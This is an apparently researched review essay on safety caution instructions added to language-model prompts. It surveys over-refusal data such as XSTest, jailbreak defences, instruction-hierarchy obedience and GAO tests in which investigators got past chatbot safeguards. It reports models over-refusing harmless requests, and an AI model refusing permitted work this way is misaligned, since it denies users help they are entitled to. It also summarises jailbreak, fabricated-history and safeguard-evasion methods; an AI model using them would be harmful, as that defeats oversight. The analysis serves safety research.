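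A provider can set a lower threshold for a caution than for a block, because a harmless user who is wrongly flagged still gets an answer. It could also use two thresholds on the same score, adding a caution above the first and blocking above the second, like the two limits on *p* in the theory. The right level also depends on what the model can do. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin around its cyber classifiers because the model had become more capable. These classifiers block requests, so users inside that margin lose more than they would under a caution.

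A caution instruction is harder for a user to imitate if it is in the system prompt. Putting it at the end of the user's message keeps it next to the request, even in a long conversation. This probably takes less computation as well. Providers often cache a prompt's opening, which means they store its processed form and reuse it for as long as the text stays the same. If the system inserts a warning near the start, the model has to reprocess everything after it. Willison notes that Anthropic puts the current date a few lines from the end of the system prompt, which makes sense for the same reason.

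Anthropic tells Claude to follow the long-conversation reminder only when it is relevant, which limits the damage if the reminder appears in the wrong conversation. Its standing rules on child safety use words like "never" and "must refuse" because the company accepts more refusals of harmless requests in that area. Conditional wording leaves more to the main model's judgment, so it works only if that judgment is good. If the wording is vague, a model might simply write a shorter answer to the payroll request, dropping the list of warning signs for staff and keeping the most convincing version of the email.

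OpenAI's routing applies to one message, while some of Anthropic's standing rules last for the rest of the conversation. After Claude refuses a request for child-safety reasons, it must treat everything that follows with "extreme caution". After Fable 5.1 refuses to reproduce song lyrics, it must also refuse narrower or reworded versions of the request. These rules address users who keep rephrasing. If a classifier catches 89% of harmful messages, as Granite Guardian did in Huang and colleagues' tests, and its errors are independent, it has about a 44% chance of missing at least one of five versions. Caution that lasts beyond the first flag would cover the later versions, but it would also affect every other question that a wrongly flagged manager asks about his training exercise.

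Telling the model about the classifier's error rate should make it less likely to treat a flag as proof that a request is harmful, though an attacker could then try to persuade it that a particular flag is a mistake. The Opus 5 prompt states that the safeguards that redirect some Fable queries to Opus 5 sometimes catch harmless requests, but the passage on reminders doesn't say this about the classifiers that trigger the reminders.

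Users who know their request was flagged can explain it, switch to another service or complain. The argument against telling them appears in the Fable 5.1 prompt. When Claude declines or limits an answer for child-safety reasons, Anthropic tells it to state the principle but not which cues it noticed or where the line is, because explaining these "teaches how to reframe around it". That is a good reason to hide the details of a detection method, but a weaker reason to hide that a safeguard changed the answer. OpenAI's subscribers were objecting to this second kind of concealment.

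### What the providers have measured

In October 2025, OpenAI published results for sensitive conversations. Clinicians judged that an updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. In an automated test on more than 1,000 such conversations, the updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous GPT-5.

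These effect sizes compare models rather than ChatGPT with and without routing. They suggest that someone in crisis who is moved from GPT-4o to the updated GPT-5 would get a better answer. They don't measure how many people in crisis the router misses or how much worse the experience becomes for people it moves by mistake. In the notation of the theory section, a 52% reduction would make *r* about 0.48 if all undesired answers were equally harmful. Routing would then be worth considering only if harmless users lost less than 52% of the benefit, and OpenAI's results don't include the size of that loss. OpenAI also describes how it routes cyber requests, but without a comparable test of the effect.

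Anthropic's evidence that added text works comes from instructions that are always present. In the system card (a report on a model's tests) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the models handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did and had room for improvement on child safety. Updates to claude.ai's system prompt "largely dealt with" these problems, according to the summary. This suggests that a provider can fix a weakness by adding text after training the model. But "largely" doesn't measure the improvement. The updates also don't apply to the API, so people who use Claude through other companies' products don't get them automatically.

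In the later system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says the model's cyber classifiers cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. It defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", which excludes harmless requests blocked because they fall inside the deliberate safety margin. If Anthropic widened that margin, the number of false positives by this definition could fall while the number of blocked harmless requests rose.

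The companies' documents show that response steering, the six reminders and Slack's modified requests exist, but don't report how much effect they have. Anthropic may well have tested its reminders internally. Without published results, though, its continued use of them is only weak evidence that they improve answers, since it could keep them for other reasons, such as their low cost.

### The US government's covert tests

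In spring 2026, staff at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, secretly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help someone plan an attack. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the requests triggered safeguards on all four platforms, including refusals, removed information and account suspensions. The investigators got past these safeguards and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours of testing. They combined it with outside sources and their own experience, and GAO judged the resulting plans "largely viable".

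Kevin Walsh of GAO said the agency's test results provide evidence that the products "are not fully in the control of the companies", according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). That is a fair claim about what can happen, but GAO tested each chatbot only once. It agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results don't support comparisons between platforms. It also kept secret which chatbot gave which answers.

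IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) describes further objections from the companies. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. OpenAI argued that the report didn't always separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators had added. Google pointed out that the tests used earlier models. OpenAI also replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported that it generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. The report includes no outside verification of this result, and replaying old requests doesn't show what would happen if an investigator adapted to the new model's answers.

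*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that OpenAI reviewed the original 325 responses and found that only three, less than 1%, fell short of its current policy. GAO judged that the conversations as a whole had produced information someone could use in an attack. Both findings can be true, because someone can assemble a plan from answers that each look acceptable, or the few bad answers can contain most of the danger. A provider that evaluates a caution instruction by grading each answer separately could therefore miss the most serious harm.

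Some of the companies' responses also came too late to keep the user from reading an answer, though such enforcement may stop the user's next attempt. IBTimes UK reports that one company suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, though GAO couldn't tell whether these removals were safety measures or errors.

The tests provide only indirect evidence about caution instructions. GAO observed complete products, so its results don't show whether any model received such an instruction or how it responded. The tests also didn't measure over-refusal, and the investigators pursued plainly harmful goals, while a gray-area query may come from someone with an ordinary purpose.

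## Experiments on caution wording added to every prompt

Providers publish few measurements of their own caution instructions, so most of the controlled evidence comes from outside researchers. They usually add the same safety text to every request and compare the answers with the model's answers without it. In the earliest experiments, researchers found that a few sentences could stop many jailbreaks. When researchers also counted refusals of harmless requests, they found that such sentences increased them.

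### Self-reminders and XSTest

In psychology, a self-reminder is a cue that helps a person stick to an intended behavior. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, tried the idea on ChatGPT. They added a short text before the user's message, telling the model to be responsible and avoid "harmful or misleading content", and repeated most of it after the message. They combined 58 jailbreaks from a public website with ten malicious instructions, such as requests for deceptive emails or malicious software, and ran the 580 resulting prompts with and without the reminder.

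The reminder cut the jailbreak success rate from 67.2% to 19.3% on the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, from 20.0% to 4.7% on GPT-4, and from 14.2% to 5.0% on Meta's Llama 2. On Vicuna, an open model whose developers had put little emphasis on human values in its training, the rate fell only from 86.7% to 69.6%. Xie and colleagues suggest that a reminder works only if the model has already learned the relevant values. They kept only jailbreaks that worked on undefended ChatGPT more than 20% of the time, so a typical jailbreak of that period would have succeeded less than 67.2% of the time without the reminder.

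The reminder was also weak against one kind of attack on private data. When the attacker faked an earlier message in which ChatGPT agreed to break its rules, ChatGPT revealed email addresses from one set in 80.0% of attempts, compared with 93.2% without the reminder. Yang and colleagues' fabricated histories were similarly effective against newer models.

Xie and colleagues checked for side effects by running ChatGPT with the reminder on twelve standard language tasks, such as translation and summarizing. Most scores barely changed. The largest drop, from 72.9% to 69.0%, was in judging whether one sentence follows from another, perhaps because the reminder made ChatGPT choose "neutral" more often. But none of these tasks sound dangerous, so they couldn't show whether the reminder made ChatGPT refuse harmless questions that do.

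*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for that problem with 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process (stop a running program), and 200 unsafe prompts made by small edits, such as changing the process to a person. The researchers ran two open models, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, with and without a safety system prompt. Llama 2's prompt came from Meta and listed seven kinds of content to avoid, including "harmful" and "illegal" content. Mistral's was shorter, with an instruction to use "care, respect, and truth" followed by a short list of things to avoid. Three of the researchers labeled the answers by hand.

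| Model | Safety prompt | Harmless prompts: full + partial refusals | Unsafe prompts: full + partial refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | No | 14% + 15.6% | 97.5% + 2.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | Yes | 38% + 21.6% | 99.5% + 0.5% |
| Mistral 7B | No | 0.8% + 0.8% | 23.5% + 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | 9.6% + 9.2% | 87.5% + 9% |

Llama 2 already refused nearly every unsafe prompt, so adding the safety text mainly increased over-refusal. When asked where to buy a can of coke, Llama 2 listed shops without the system prompt but, with it, treated the question as a request for illegal drugs. Mistral 7B had been answering most unsafe prompts in full, and adding the safety text prevented far more harmful answers than harmless ones.

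The changes were also erratic. With its safety prompt, Mistral 7B refused to justify discrimination against non-binary and Romani people but readily justified discrimination against trans and disabled people. Röttger and colleagues think the models were reacting to single words rather than to the meaning of the whole prompt, and that the system prompts triggered this oversensitivity inconsistently. They called system prompts "a crude and inconsistent method" of steering the models they tested, though they thought better prompts and more capable models might give better results. Meta stopped recommending the Llama 2 prompt after criticism, including in an earlier version of this study.

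### Why harmless and harmful queries move together

A safety prompt could reduce harmful answers by helping the model recognize harmful queries, or by making it more likely to refuse queries it already recognizes as harmful. The first should help with gray-area queries, while the second would make the model refuse more queries of every kind.

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, examined the hidden states of eight small open models. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that represents the input inside the model. They wrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless "how to" questions, in pairs that shared a verb, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge. For each question, they recorded the hidden state just before the model began to answer. They then reduced each list to two numbers that captured most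 of the variation, so that each question could be plotted as a point.

Without any safety prompt, the harmful and harmless points already lay largely on opposite sides of a line, and adding a prompt didn't separate them noticeably further. It moved both groups in similar directions, usually partly toward the region where the model refuses more often. This supports the second explanation. The groups probably move together because the safety text is the same for every question, so most of its effect doesn't depend on the question. Queries just short of the refusal boundary then cross it, whether they are harmful or harmless. A request like the payroll email probably starts near that boundary.

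The finding is limited because a two-dimensional plot leaves out much of a hidden state. The harmless questions were also easy, since the researchers had removed any that GPT-3.5 refused. Distinguishing a question about a bridge from one about a false narrative doesn't show that a model can distinguish a manager from a scammer when both send the same text.

Zheng and colleagues then tried to make a prompt that pushes the two groups apart. Their method, Directed Representation Optimization, leaves the model unchanged and replaces the words of the safety prompt with lists of numbers that training can adjust. It works in three steps:

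1. Fit a score *R*(*x*) that predicts from a hidden state *x* how likely the model is to refuse.
2. For each training question, compare the score under the adjusted prompt, *R*(*x*₁), with the score under the original prompt, *R*(*x*₀).
3. Adjust the prompt to reduce −log σ(*R*(*x*₁) − *R*(*x*₀)) for harmful questions and −log(1 − σ(*R*(*x*₁) − *R*(*x*₀))) for harmless ones, where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

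The first expression in step 3 shrinks as the refusal score rises, and the second shrinks as the score falls. Training therefore moves harmful questions toward refusal and harmless ones away from it. A third term penalizes other changes to the hidden state, because the quality of ordinary answers fell sharply without it.

Starting from Llama 2's safety prompt, the method reduced average compliance with one set of harmful instructions from 10.3% to 1.4%. With no prompt, the rate was 49.4%. Refusals of new harmless questions fell from 7.1% to 2.0%, so added input can reduce both errors. However, the researchers produced those questions in the same way as the training questions, and they didn't report how the method handles harmless questions that sound dangerous.

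When the researchers looked for the words closest to the trained prompt's numbers, they got almost exactly the original text, so the training hadn't found better wording. Such a prompt also loses much of the appeal of a caution instruction, because a provider would need access to the model's internals to make it, and nobody could read it or edit one rule in it.

### Newer models and the old trade-off

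Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people make yes-or-no judgments, separates the same two explanations using only a model's answers. If *h* is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and *a* is the share of safe requests that it refuses, then:

- discriminability = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*a*)
- criterion = −½[*z*(*h*) + *z*(*a*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. Discriminability is higher when the model's refusals are more concentrated on unsafe requests. The criterion is lower when the model refuses more readily overall.

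Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied these measures to 13 models and 72 system prompts from eight families, including orders to refuse, advice to answer directly, and advice to clarify the user's intent. The family affected the criterion much more than it affected discriminability. All 13 models refused more readily under the orders to refuse than under the advice to answer.

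A model with about average discriminability (2.37) and the mean criterion for the "answer" prompts (0.553) would refuse roughly 74% of unsafe requests and 4% of safe ones. With the mean criterion for the "refuse" prompts (0.302), those rates would be roughly 81% and 7%. The instruction to refuse would prevent more harm, but the model would also refuse more safe requests because it would be no better at telling the two apart.

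The models included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but because of cost these three answered only 28 to 30 XSTest prompts under each system prompt. Only eight of the 28 prompts that all the models answered were unsafe, so one changed answer moves the refusal rate on unsafe prompts by 12.5 percentage points. The overall pattern held on those 28, but most of the evidence comes from the ten open models, which answered 850 requests each.

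The scoring also doesn't separate safe partial answers from harmful ones, a distinction that is important for gray-area queries. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted every answer other than a refusal as a failure to refuse, so a model that gives a scammer only general advice on spotting phishing gets the same mark as one that writes the attack. A caution that turned harmful answers into safe partial answers would therefore not improve the score, and it could lower the measured discriminability if it also turned some refusals into partial answers.

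Two other studies from 2026 report both kinds of error for a single safety prompt. *PsychoSafe* (2026) tested the open model Qwen3.5-27B on XSTest with the study's own safety prompt added. Refusals of unsafe prompts rose from 59.0% to 78.5%, and refusals of harmless ones rose from 13.2% to 24.0%. By the formulas above, discriminability rose only from about 1.34 to 1.50, while the criterion fell from 0.44 to −0.04, so most of the change was a greater tendency to refuse. A version of the model with extra training refused as few as 3.6% of the harmless prompts, but the added safety prompt produced the study's largest gain in refusals of unsafe ones.

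*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a less obvious kind of attack, in which the model received incomplete fragments of a harmful plan, followed by a neutral request to put them together. Adding a system prompt that told the model to consider whether the result would be harmful raised the share of safe responses from 68% to 97% for GPT-oss-20b, from 20% to 76% for GPT-4.1 and from 78% to 99% for GPT-5.2. On 100 harmless but sensitive questions, outright refusals also rose, from 4.7% to 11.7% for GPT-oss-20b and from 2.3% to 13.3% for GPT-5.2.

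Here the prompt seems to have improved discriminability as well. By the formulas, it rose from about 2.1 to 3.1 for GPT-oss-20b and from 2.8 to 3.4 for GPT-5.2, but these figures are rough because the harmful and harmless tests had different formats. The improvement is plausible because the danger isn't visible in any one fragment, so an instruction to examine the combined result prompts a check the model might otherwise skip. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the models could already detect the harm in the question.

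The next table converts these results into *r* and *d* from the theory section, where *r* is the share of harm that remains under a caution and *d* is the share of benefit that harmless users lose. Partial refusals of XSTest prompts count as refusals, and all unsafe answers count as equally harmful.

| Model | Harmful requests with an unsafe answer, without → with the prompt | Harmless requests refused, without → with the prompt | *r* | *d* |
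|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0% → 0% | 29.6% → 59.6% | Undefined | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0% → 3.5% | 1.6% → 18.8% | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.0% → 21.5% | 13.2% → 24.0% | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 32% → 3% | 4.7% → 11.7% | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | 22% → 1% | 2.3% → 13.3% | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Over-refusal rises in every row, so the trade-off persists. But except for Llama 2, which had no harmful answers left to prevent, *r* + *d* is well below 1, so the prompts did much better than refusing at random. A prompt can do this without helping the model recognize harm, because a model that can already tell most harmful requests from harmless ones will direct most of its extra refusals at the harmful ones.

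Researchers have also tried putting the caution inside the reasoning that some models write before they answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) tested methods that open the reasoning with a safety text, pause it for self-checks, or insert reminders when the model seems about to decide. These methods also showed a tradeoff between safety on harmful prompts and helpfulness on harmless ones. The tradeoff was strongest in Olmo-3-7B-Think, a small open model. The result matched the paper's prediction, which was based on the view that models make little use of their reasoning to deliberate about safety. If that is right, a reminder either changes little or makes the model continue text that already gives reasons not to help.

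### Comparing the wordings

Changing the tone of a reminder has made little difference. Xie and colleagues wrote versions that reminded, warned or praised ChatGPT, and all three stopped many jailbreaks. Praise did slightly better than the others.

The content of the text matters more. Zheng and colleagues gave the same eight models Llama 2's full safety prompt, with its list of prohibited content, then a shortened version of it, and then Mistral's more general prompt. The table shows each prompt's results, averaged across the models.

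| Safety prompt | Harmful questions answered | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama 2's full prompt | 5.4% | 7.9% |
| Llama 2's prompt, shortened | 12.6% | 6.1% |
| Mistral's prompt | 8.4% | 5.1% |

The full prompt prevented more harmful answers than the other two and caused the most over-refusal, as the trade-off would suggest. But the shortened prompt did worse than Mistral's on both measures, so a prompt can cause more over-refusal without preventing more harmful answers. Much of that gap comes from two models. An early version of Mistral's model answered 55% of the harmful questions under the shortened prompt, compared with 31% under Mistral's prompt and 20% under the full one. The three prompts differ in length, tone and content, so the experiment can't show that the list of prohibitions caused the difference.

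Telling a model to refuse and advising it to weigh intent can lead to different kinds of answer. Gupta and Tanwisuth sorted more than 2.4 million responses by what the model did. Orders to refuse, such as "Avoid helping with unsafe requests", raised the share of refusals from 15.5% under the other families of instructions to 20.8%. Advice to check ambiguous intent before proceeding raised the share of clarifying questions from 32.3% to 47.4%. Advice to help as far as is safe raised the share of bounded answers with safe alternatives from 2.8% to 6.8%. For the payroll request, the first wording might produce a refusal, the second a question about who approved the exercise, and the third an email without the fake login page. These differences could matter more to the manager than a small change in the refusal rate.

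These shares are rough, because about three quarters of the requests in the full test set came from a test of conflicting instructions. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, made the first classification of each response without seeing the request. In a check of 105 responses, one person agreed with the final labels 68.6% of the time, and most disagreements involved safe help, the category closest to a partial answer.

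Advice to clarify intent scored slightly lower on discriminability than advice to answer directly (2.28 compared with 2.46). Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which counts a clarifying question as a failure to refuse. Gupta and Tanwisuth didn't continue the conversations to see whether the questions led to better answers.

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote each kind of prompt at three levels of detail: a vague priority, explicit conditions, and explicit conditions with a fallback for uncertain cases. The average criterion fell from 0.506 to 0.435 to 0.363 as the detail increased, meaning that the models refused more readily, with no reliable change in discriminability. Yet some of the most detailed prompts warned against over-refusal. One read in part, "Do not over-refuse benign analysis or transformation tasks". Perhaps each added condition also gives the model another reason to suspect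 the request. A provider can't assume that telling a model more precisely when to be cautious will reduce over-refusal.

### From every request to flagged requests

These experiments show that added wording changes how models behave, but none of them used a classifier to decide which requests got the text, so they don't show that a note sent only with flagged requests improves the answers. They also didn't concentrate on gray-area queries. Röttger and colleagues deliberately made each harmless prompt clearly safe and each contrasting prompt clearly unsafe, so the payroll email would fit neither group.

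A trigger could help by limiting the added text to requests that are more likely to be harmful. The GPT-5.2 prompt caused 11 more refusals per 100 harmless requests and prevented 21 unsafe answers per 100 harmful ones. If one harmful answer is as bad as 100 mistaken refusals, the prompt is worth adding when the odds that a request is harmful exceed 11/(21 × 100), or about 0.5%. In traffic where one request in a thousand is harmful, adding it everywhere would do more harm than good, assuming it caused mistaken refusals as often for ordinary requests as for the sensitive ones in the test. Among requests flagged at Granite Guardian's error rates, about 1.1% are harmful, which is high enough to justify adding the text.

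That calculation assumes the prompt would have the same effect on flagged requests, but a model may overreact to a note about one particular user. The effect also depends on what the note says about the request and whether the model gives it priority. If a triggered note makes the model more likely to refuse any query, as Zheng and colleagues' safety prompts did, the model will refuse many more people like the payroll manager.

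## Experiments on whether models obey an added instruction

A warning attached to the payroll request does nothing if the main model gives it less weight than the manager's own words, but too much weight leads the model to refuse the request or lecture the manager about fraud. Researchers have mostly measured the first problem by giving a model two contradictory instructions and checking which one it follows.

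### The intended order of authority

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued that many attacks worked because models gave a developer's system prompt about the same priority as text from users and third parties. They compared this to an operating system that lets anyone run programs with full privileges. They proposed that a model should rank the system prompt first, the user's messages second, and third-party text, such as web pages and other tool results, last.

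A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction unless it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. If a developer sets up a bot to sell cars and a customer asks it to speak Spanish, the bot should speak Spanish. If the customer orders it to sell a car for $1, the bot should ignore the order, or refuse if it can't otherwise continue. By the same rule, a caution against building fake login pages shouldn't stop the model from writing the payroll email, because the manager never asked for a login page.

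Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible ones, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, put the pieces at different levels of the ranking, and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For conflicting ones, they mostly trained it to answer as if the lower-ranked instruction weren't there. Robustness improved by up to 63% on their main tests. Resistance to jailbreaks improved by over 30%, although the training data included no jailbreaks. Explaining the ranking in a system message, without the training, worked much less well. A provider therefore can't count on a line such as "this warning outranks the user" if the model hasn't learned to act on it.

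That ranking has a single level for system messages, but a provider and a developer can also disagree. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the five levels in OpenAI's Model Spec as root, system, developer, user and guideline. OpenAI controls the first two, so a caution instruction from the company should outrank instructions from the developer and the user.

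### How often the higher instruction wins

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) took 100 ordinary tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, and added pairs of contradictory demands that a program could check. For example, the system message might require at least ten sentences and the user's message fewer than five. They used six kinds of conflict and tried each in both directions, which gave 1,200 test cases.

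When the models received only one demand, they met it 74.8% to 90.8% of the time. When the demands conflicted, Qwen2.5-7B followed the system message in an average of 9.6% of cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 29.9%, GPT-4o in 40.8%, and GPT-4o mini, the highest of the six models, in 45.8%. Some of the remaining answers followed the user's message, and others met neither demand. The models also had tendencies that could override the system message's priority over the user's. All six, for instance, were more likely to follow a demand for lowercase than one for capitals, whichever message it came from. Similarly, a model that tends to refuse anything about phishing might follow a caution about phishing because of that tendency, regardless of the caution's authority.

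Newer models do much better on a newer test. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), of the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between a system rule and a user's request. On average, the models followed the system rule in 84.6% of cases. GPT-5.4 followed it in 98.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 93.1% and Qwen 3 235B in 60.4%. Models have probably improved, but the gap between the two studies doesn't measure by how much, because the studies used different conflicts and scoring.

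Compliance was 93.8% for rules about permitted topics and opinions, which are the closest to a caution instruction, but 53.2% for a ban on using any tools. It was slightly lower when a user's request conflicted with a rule without openly challenging it (83.1%) than when the user challenged the rule directly (85.8%). For example, a user might ask for "a couple of examples" when the system prompt bans the word "example". Gray-area queries are usually of this indirect kind, since the manager doesn't know that there is a rule to challenge.

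On a shared set of 99 cases, average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system prompt added firmer clauses, such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule. A third version also dictated the exact refusal, and average compliance fell to 85.0%, with DeepSeek V3.1 dropping from 88.6% to 41.1%. Dictating the refusal gives a model one more instruction it can fail to follow. A model passed only if it kept the original rule and gave the scripted refusal, so the lower scores don't show that models broke the original rule more often.

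Automated graders can also misjudge which instruction should take priority. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that models used as judges tend to prefer an answer that follows the user's instruction and violates the system prompt. On one set of examples with frequent conflicts of this kind, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. McCauley and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 300 answers and found full agreement. A provider that doesn't check its judge against human labels could conclude that a caution made the answers worse when the model had only obeyed it.

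### What disobedience costs

A caution that a model sometimes ignores is weaker but not necessarily useless. The better caution from the theory section has *r* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.2. If the model follows it 84.6% of the time and otherwise answers as if it weren't there, *r* rises to about 0.41 and *d* falls to about 0.17. When 1% of requests are harmful, the expected loss per 1,000 requests rises from 498 to about 575, still far below the 990 for refusing them all.

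The result is worse if the model follows the note less often when the sender means harm. A scammer may try to persuade the model to ignore the note, while an honest manager has no reason to. With these values, *r* + *d* exceeds 1 if the model follows the note less than about 29% as often for harmful requests as for harmless ones.

Some models show a gap that large, at least for rules about format and style. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of contradictory instructions, such as answering in the data format JSON or in plain prose. Every model followed a system instruction more than 94% of the time when nothing opposed it. When a jailbreak-style user message contradicted it, two Llama models followed it at most 2% of the time. The models that generally favored the system prompt showed no comparable drop.

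Most of the requests in these experiments are harmless, so the results measure obedience separately from the effects of safety training. With a real caution, the model's training against harmful help also encourages it to comply, so it may follow the caution more often than these figures suggest.

### Where the note is placed

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also tested whether putting an instruction in the system prompt makes models more likely to follow it. They compared how often models followed one of two competing instructions when it was in the system prompt with how often they followed it when both were in the user's message.

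| Model | Change when the instruction is in the system prompt (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +20 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +2 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −15 |
| The second Llama model | −26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −29 |

For the last three models, an instruction worked better in the user's turn than in the system prompt. Gemma 3 27B may show almost no difference because its input format has no separate system role, so the software pastes the system text into the user's turn. Within the Gemma 4 family, the benefit of the system prompt grew with model size, which suggests that the largest commercial models benefit too.

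A model can register a conflict between instructions and still disobey the added one. A simple classifier could use Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state, taken just before the answer began, to predict which instruction the model would follow. Its balanced accuracy was 97%, compared with 80% for a classifier given only the type of conflict and how the instructions were phrased. On four of the conflicts, altering the hidden state raised obedience from 13.2% to 53.0%. Repeating a caution to make sure the model registers it may therefore do little for a model like this one.

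Geng and colleagues added a line telling the model which of two demands to follow if they conflicted. The line worked about as well in the user's message as in the system message. Labeling the demands "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" made more difference than where the line appeared.

These comparisons used short prompts, so they don't test the advantage of placing a note next to the request in a long conversation. Since 28 May 2026, Anthropic has let developers put a system message there, after the user's latest message. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains that the added message takes priority from that point on over both the user's text and the original system prompt, and that the cached start of the conversation stays unchanged.

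The developer can also limit such a message to one turn, so the model no longer reads it once the user writes again. A payroll warning added this way wouldn't affect the manager's next question, but it also wouldn't cover a scammer's reworded request that the classifier missed. Anthropic gives no figures for how often its models obey these messages.

### Fading in long conversations

Instructions at the start of a conversation may lose influence as more text follows them. Anthropic's long-conversation reminder is meant to counter this. Anthropic also suggests a short refresher every several turns for some standing permissions that a developer grants mid-session. The company evidently expects some fading, but these practices don't show how much.

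The obedience rates above can't fill that gap because Geng, Balp-Straffon and McCauley and their colleagues each tested only one user message per chat. Their figures describe the first request and may not hold for the fortieth. Adding more messages to the same tests wouldn't be enough, because, as McCauley and colleagues point out, lower obedience in a longer exchange could come from a harder task, a longer text or the effects of earlier actions. A clean test would keep the request and the total length the same and change only how far back the instruction is.

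Yang and colleagues' fabricated refusals show that earlier messages can matter, but the effect came from the content of those messages, so a long conversation about spreadsheets might not have it.

### When the model gives a note too much weight

A model can also follow a note that doesn't fit the request. If most flagged requests are harmless, this affects far more users than failing to follow a note does.

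McCauley and colleagues ran 299 control cases in which the system rule stays in place but the user asks for something the rule allows. The models succeeded in 96.6% of these cases on average. In controls about permitted topics, the judge recorded an outright refusal in only 0.46% of answers and found that another 4.4% met the request only in part or not at all. Clear rules about topics therefore seldom affect requests they don't cover. A warning that a message "may involve phishing" doesn't clearly define what it covers, so it could affect other requests more often.

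Wallace and colleagues found that a model refused more harmless requests in two of their tests after they trained it to respect the ranking. One test used harmless questions about the system message, and the other used harmless requests wrapped in text that looks like a jailbreak. They designed both tests to expose this weakness and expected no noticeable effect in ordinary use. But the payroll manager is in much the same position as the users in the second test, because his harmless request looks like an attack.

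A model's answer may also mention the added instruction, which would confuse a chat user who never saw it. Geng and colleagues found that answers remarked on the contradiction between the two demands in 0.1% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 2.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 12.0% for GPT-4o and 20.3% for Llama-3.1-70B. A caution that fits the request should prompt fewer such remarks than a flat contradiction. For some models, the remark was also a sign of obeying the added instruction. When GPT-4o mentioned the conflict, it followed only the user's demand in 0.7% of cases, but Llama-3.1-8B did so in 50.3%.

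Lecturing is harder to measure, because an unwanted warning may be what the instruction called for. In the April prompt for Opus 4.7, Anthropic tells Claude to end its answers to purely factual questions about suicide by noting that the topic is sensitive and offering to help find support. A researcher may find that ending patronizing, but Claude has followed its instructions. Users' complaints about the long-conversation reminder are anecdotes, so they can't show how often Claude lectures. An experiment could attach the same instruction to requests it fits and requests it doesn't, then separately count refusals, added warnings and mentions of the instruction.

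### Notes that anyone could have typed

A model can't check who wrote a piece of text, so it has to rely on where the text appears. Chat software puts special markers around each message to show whether it comes from the system, the user or a tool, and a well-built application doesn't let users insert these markers. A note at the end of the user's message has no marker of its own, and a tag naming Anthropic looks the same whether the company or the user typed it. Anthropic therefore tells Claude to be wary of such notes when they loosen the rules.

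Labels inside a message also convey authority unreliably. Zhang and colleagues gave each instruction in a message a numbered priority tag and asked models to follow the higher-ranked one in every conflict. According to *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 42.7% of the tasks correctly and GPT-5.4 completed 39.5%, although GPT-5.4 scores above 99% on tests with only two levels. One mistake fails the whole task, so if a task requires six instructions and the errors are independent, a 40% pass rate means the model follows each one about 86% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also found that changing only the format of the tags lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8%. A provider that marks its cautions with a tag would have to test the tag as well as the wording.

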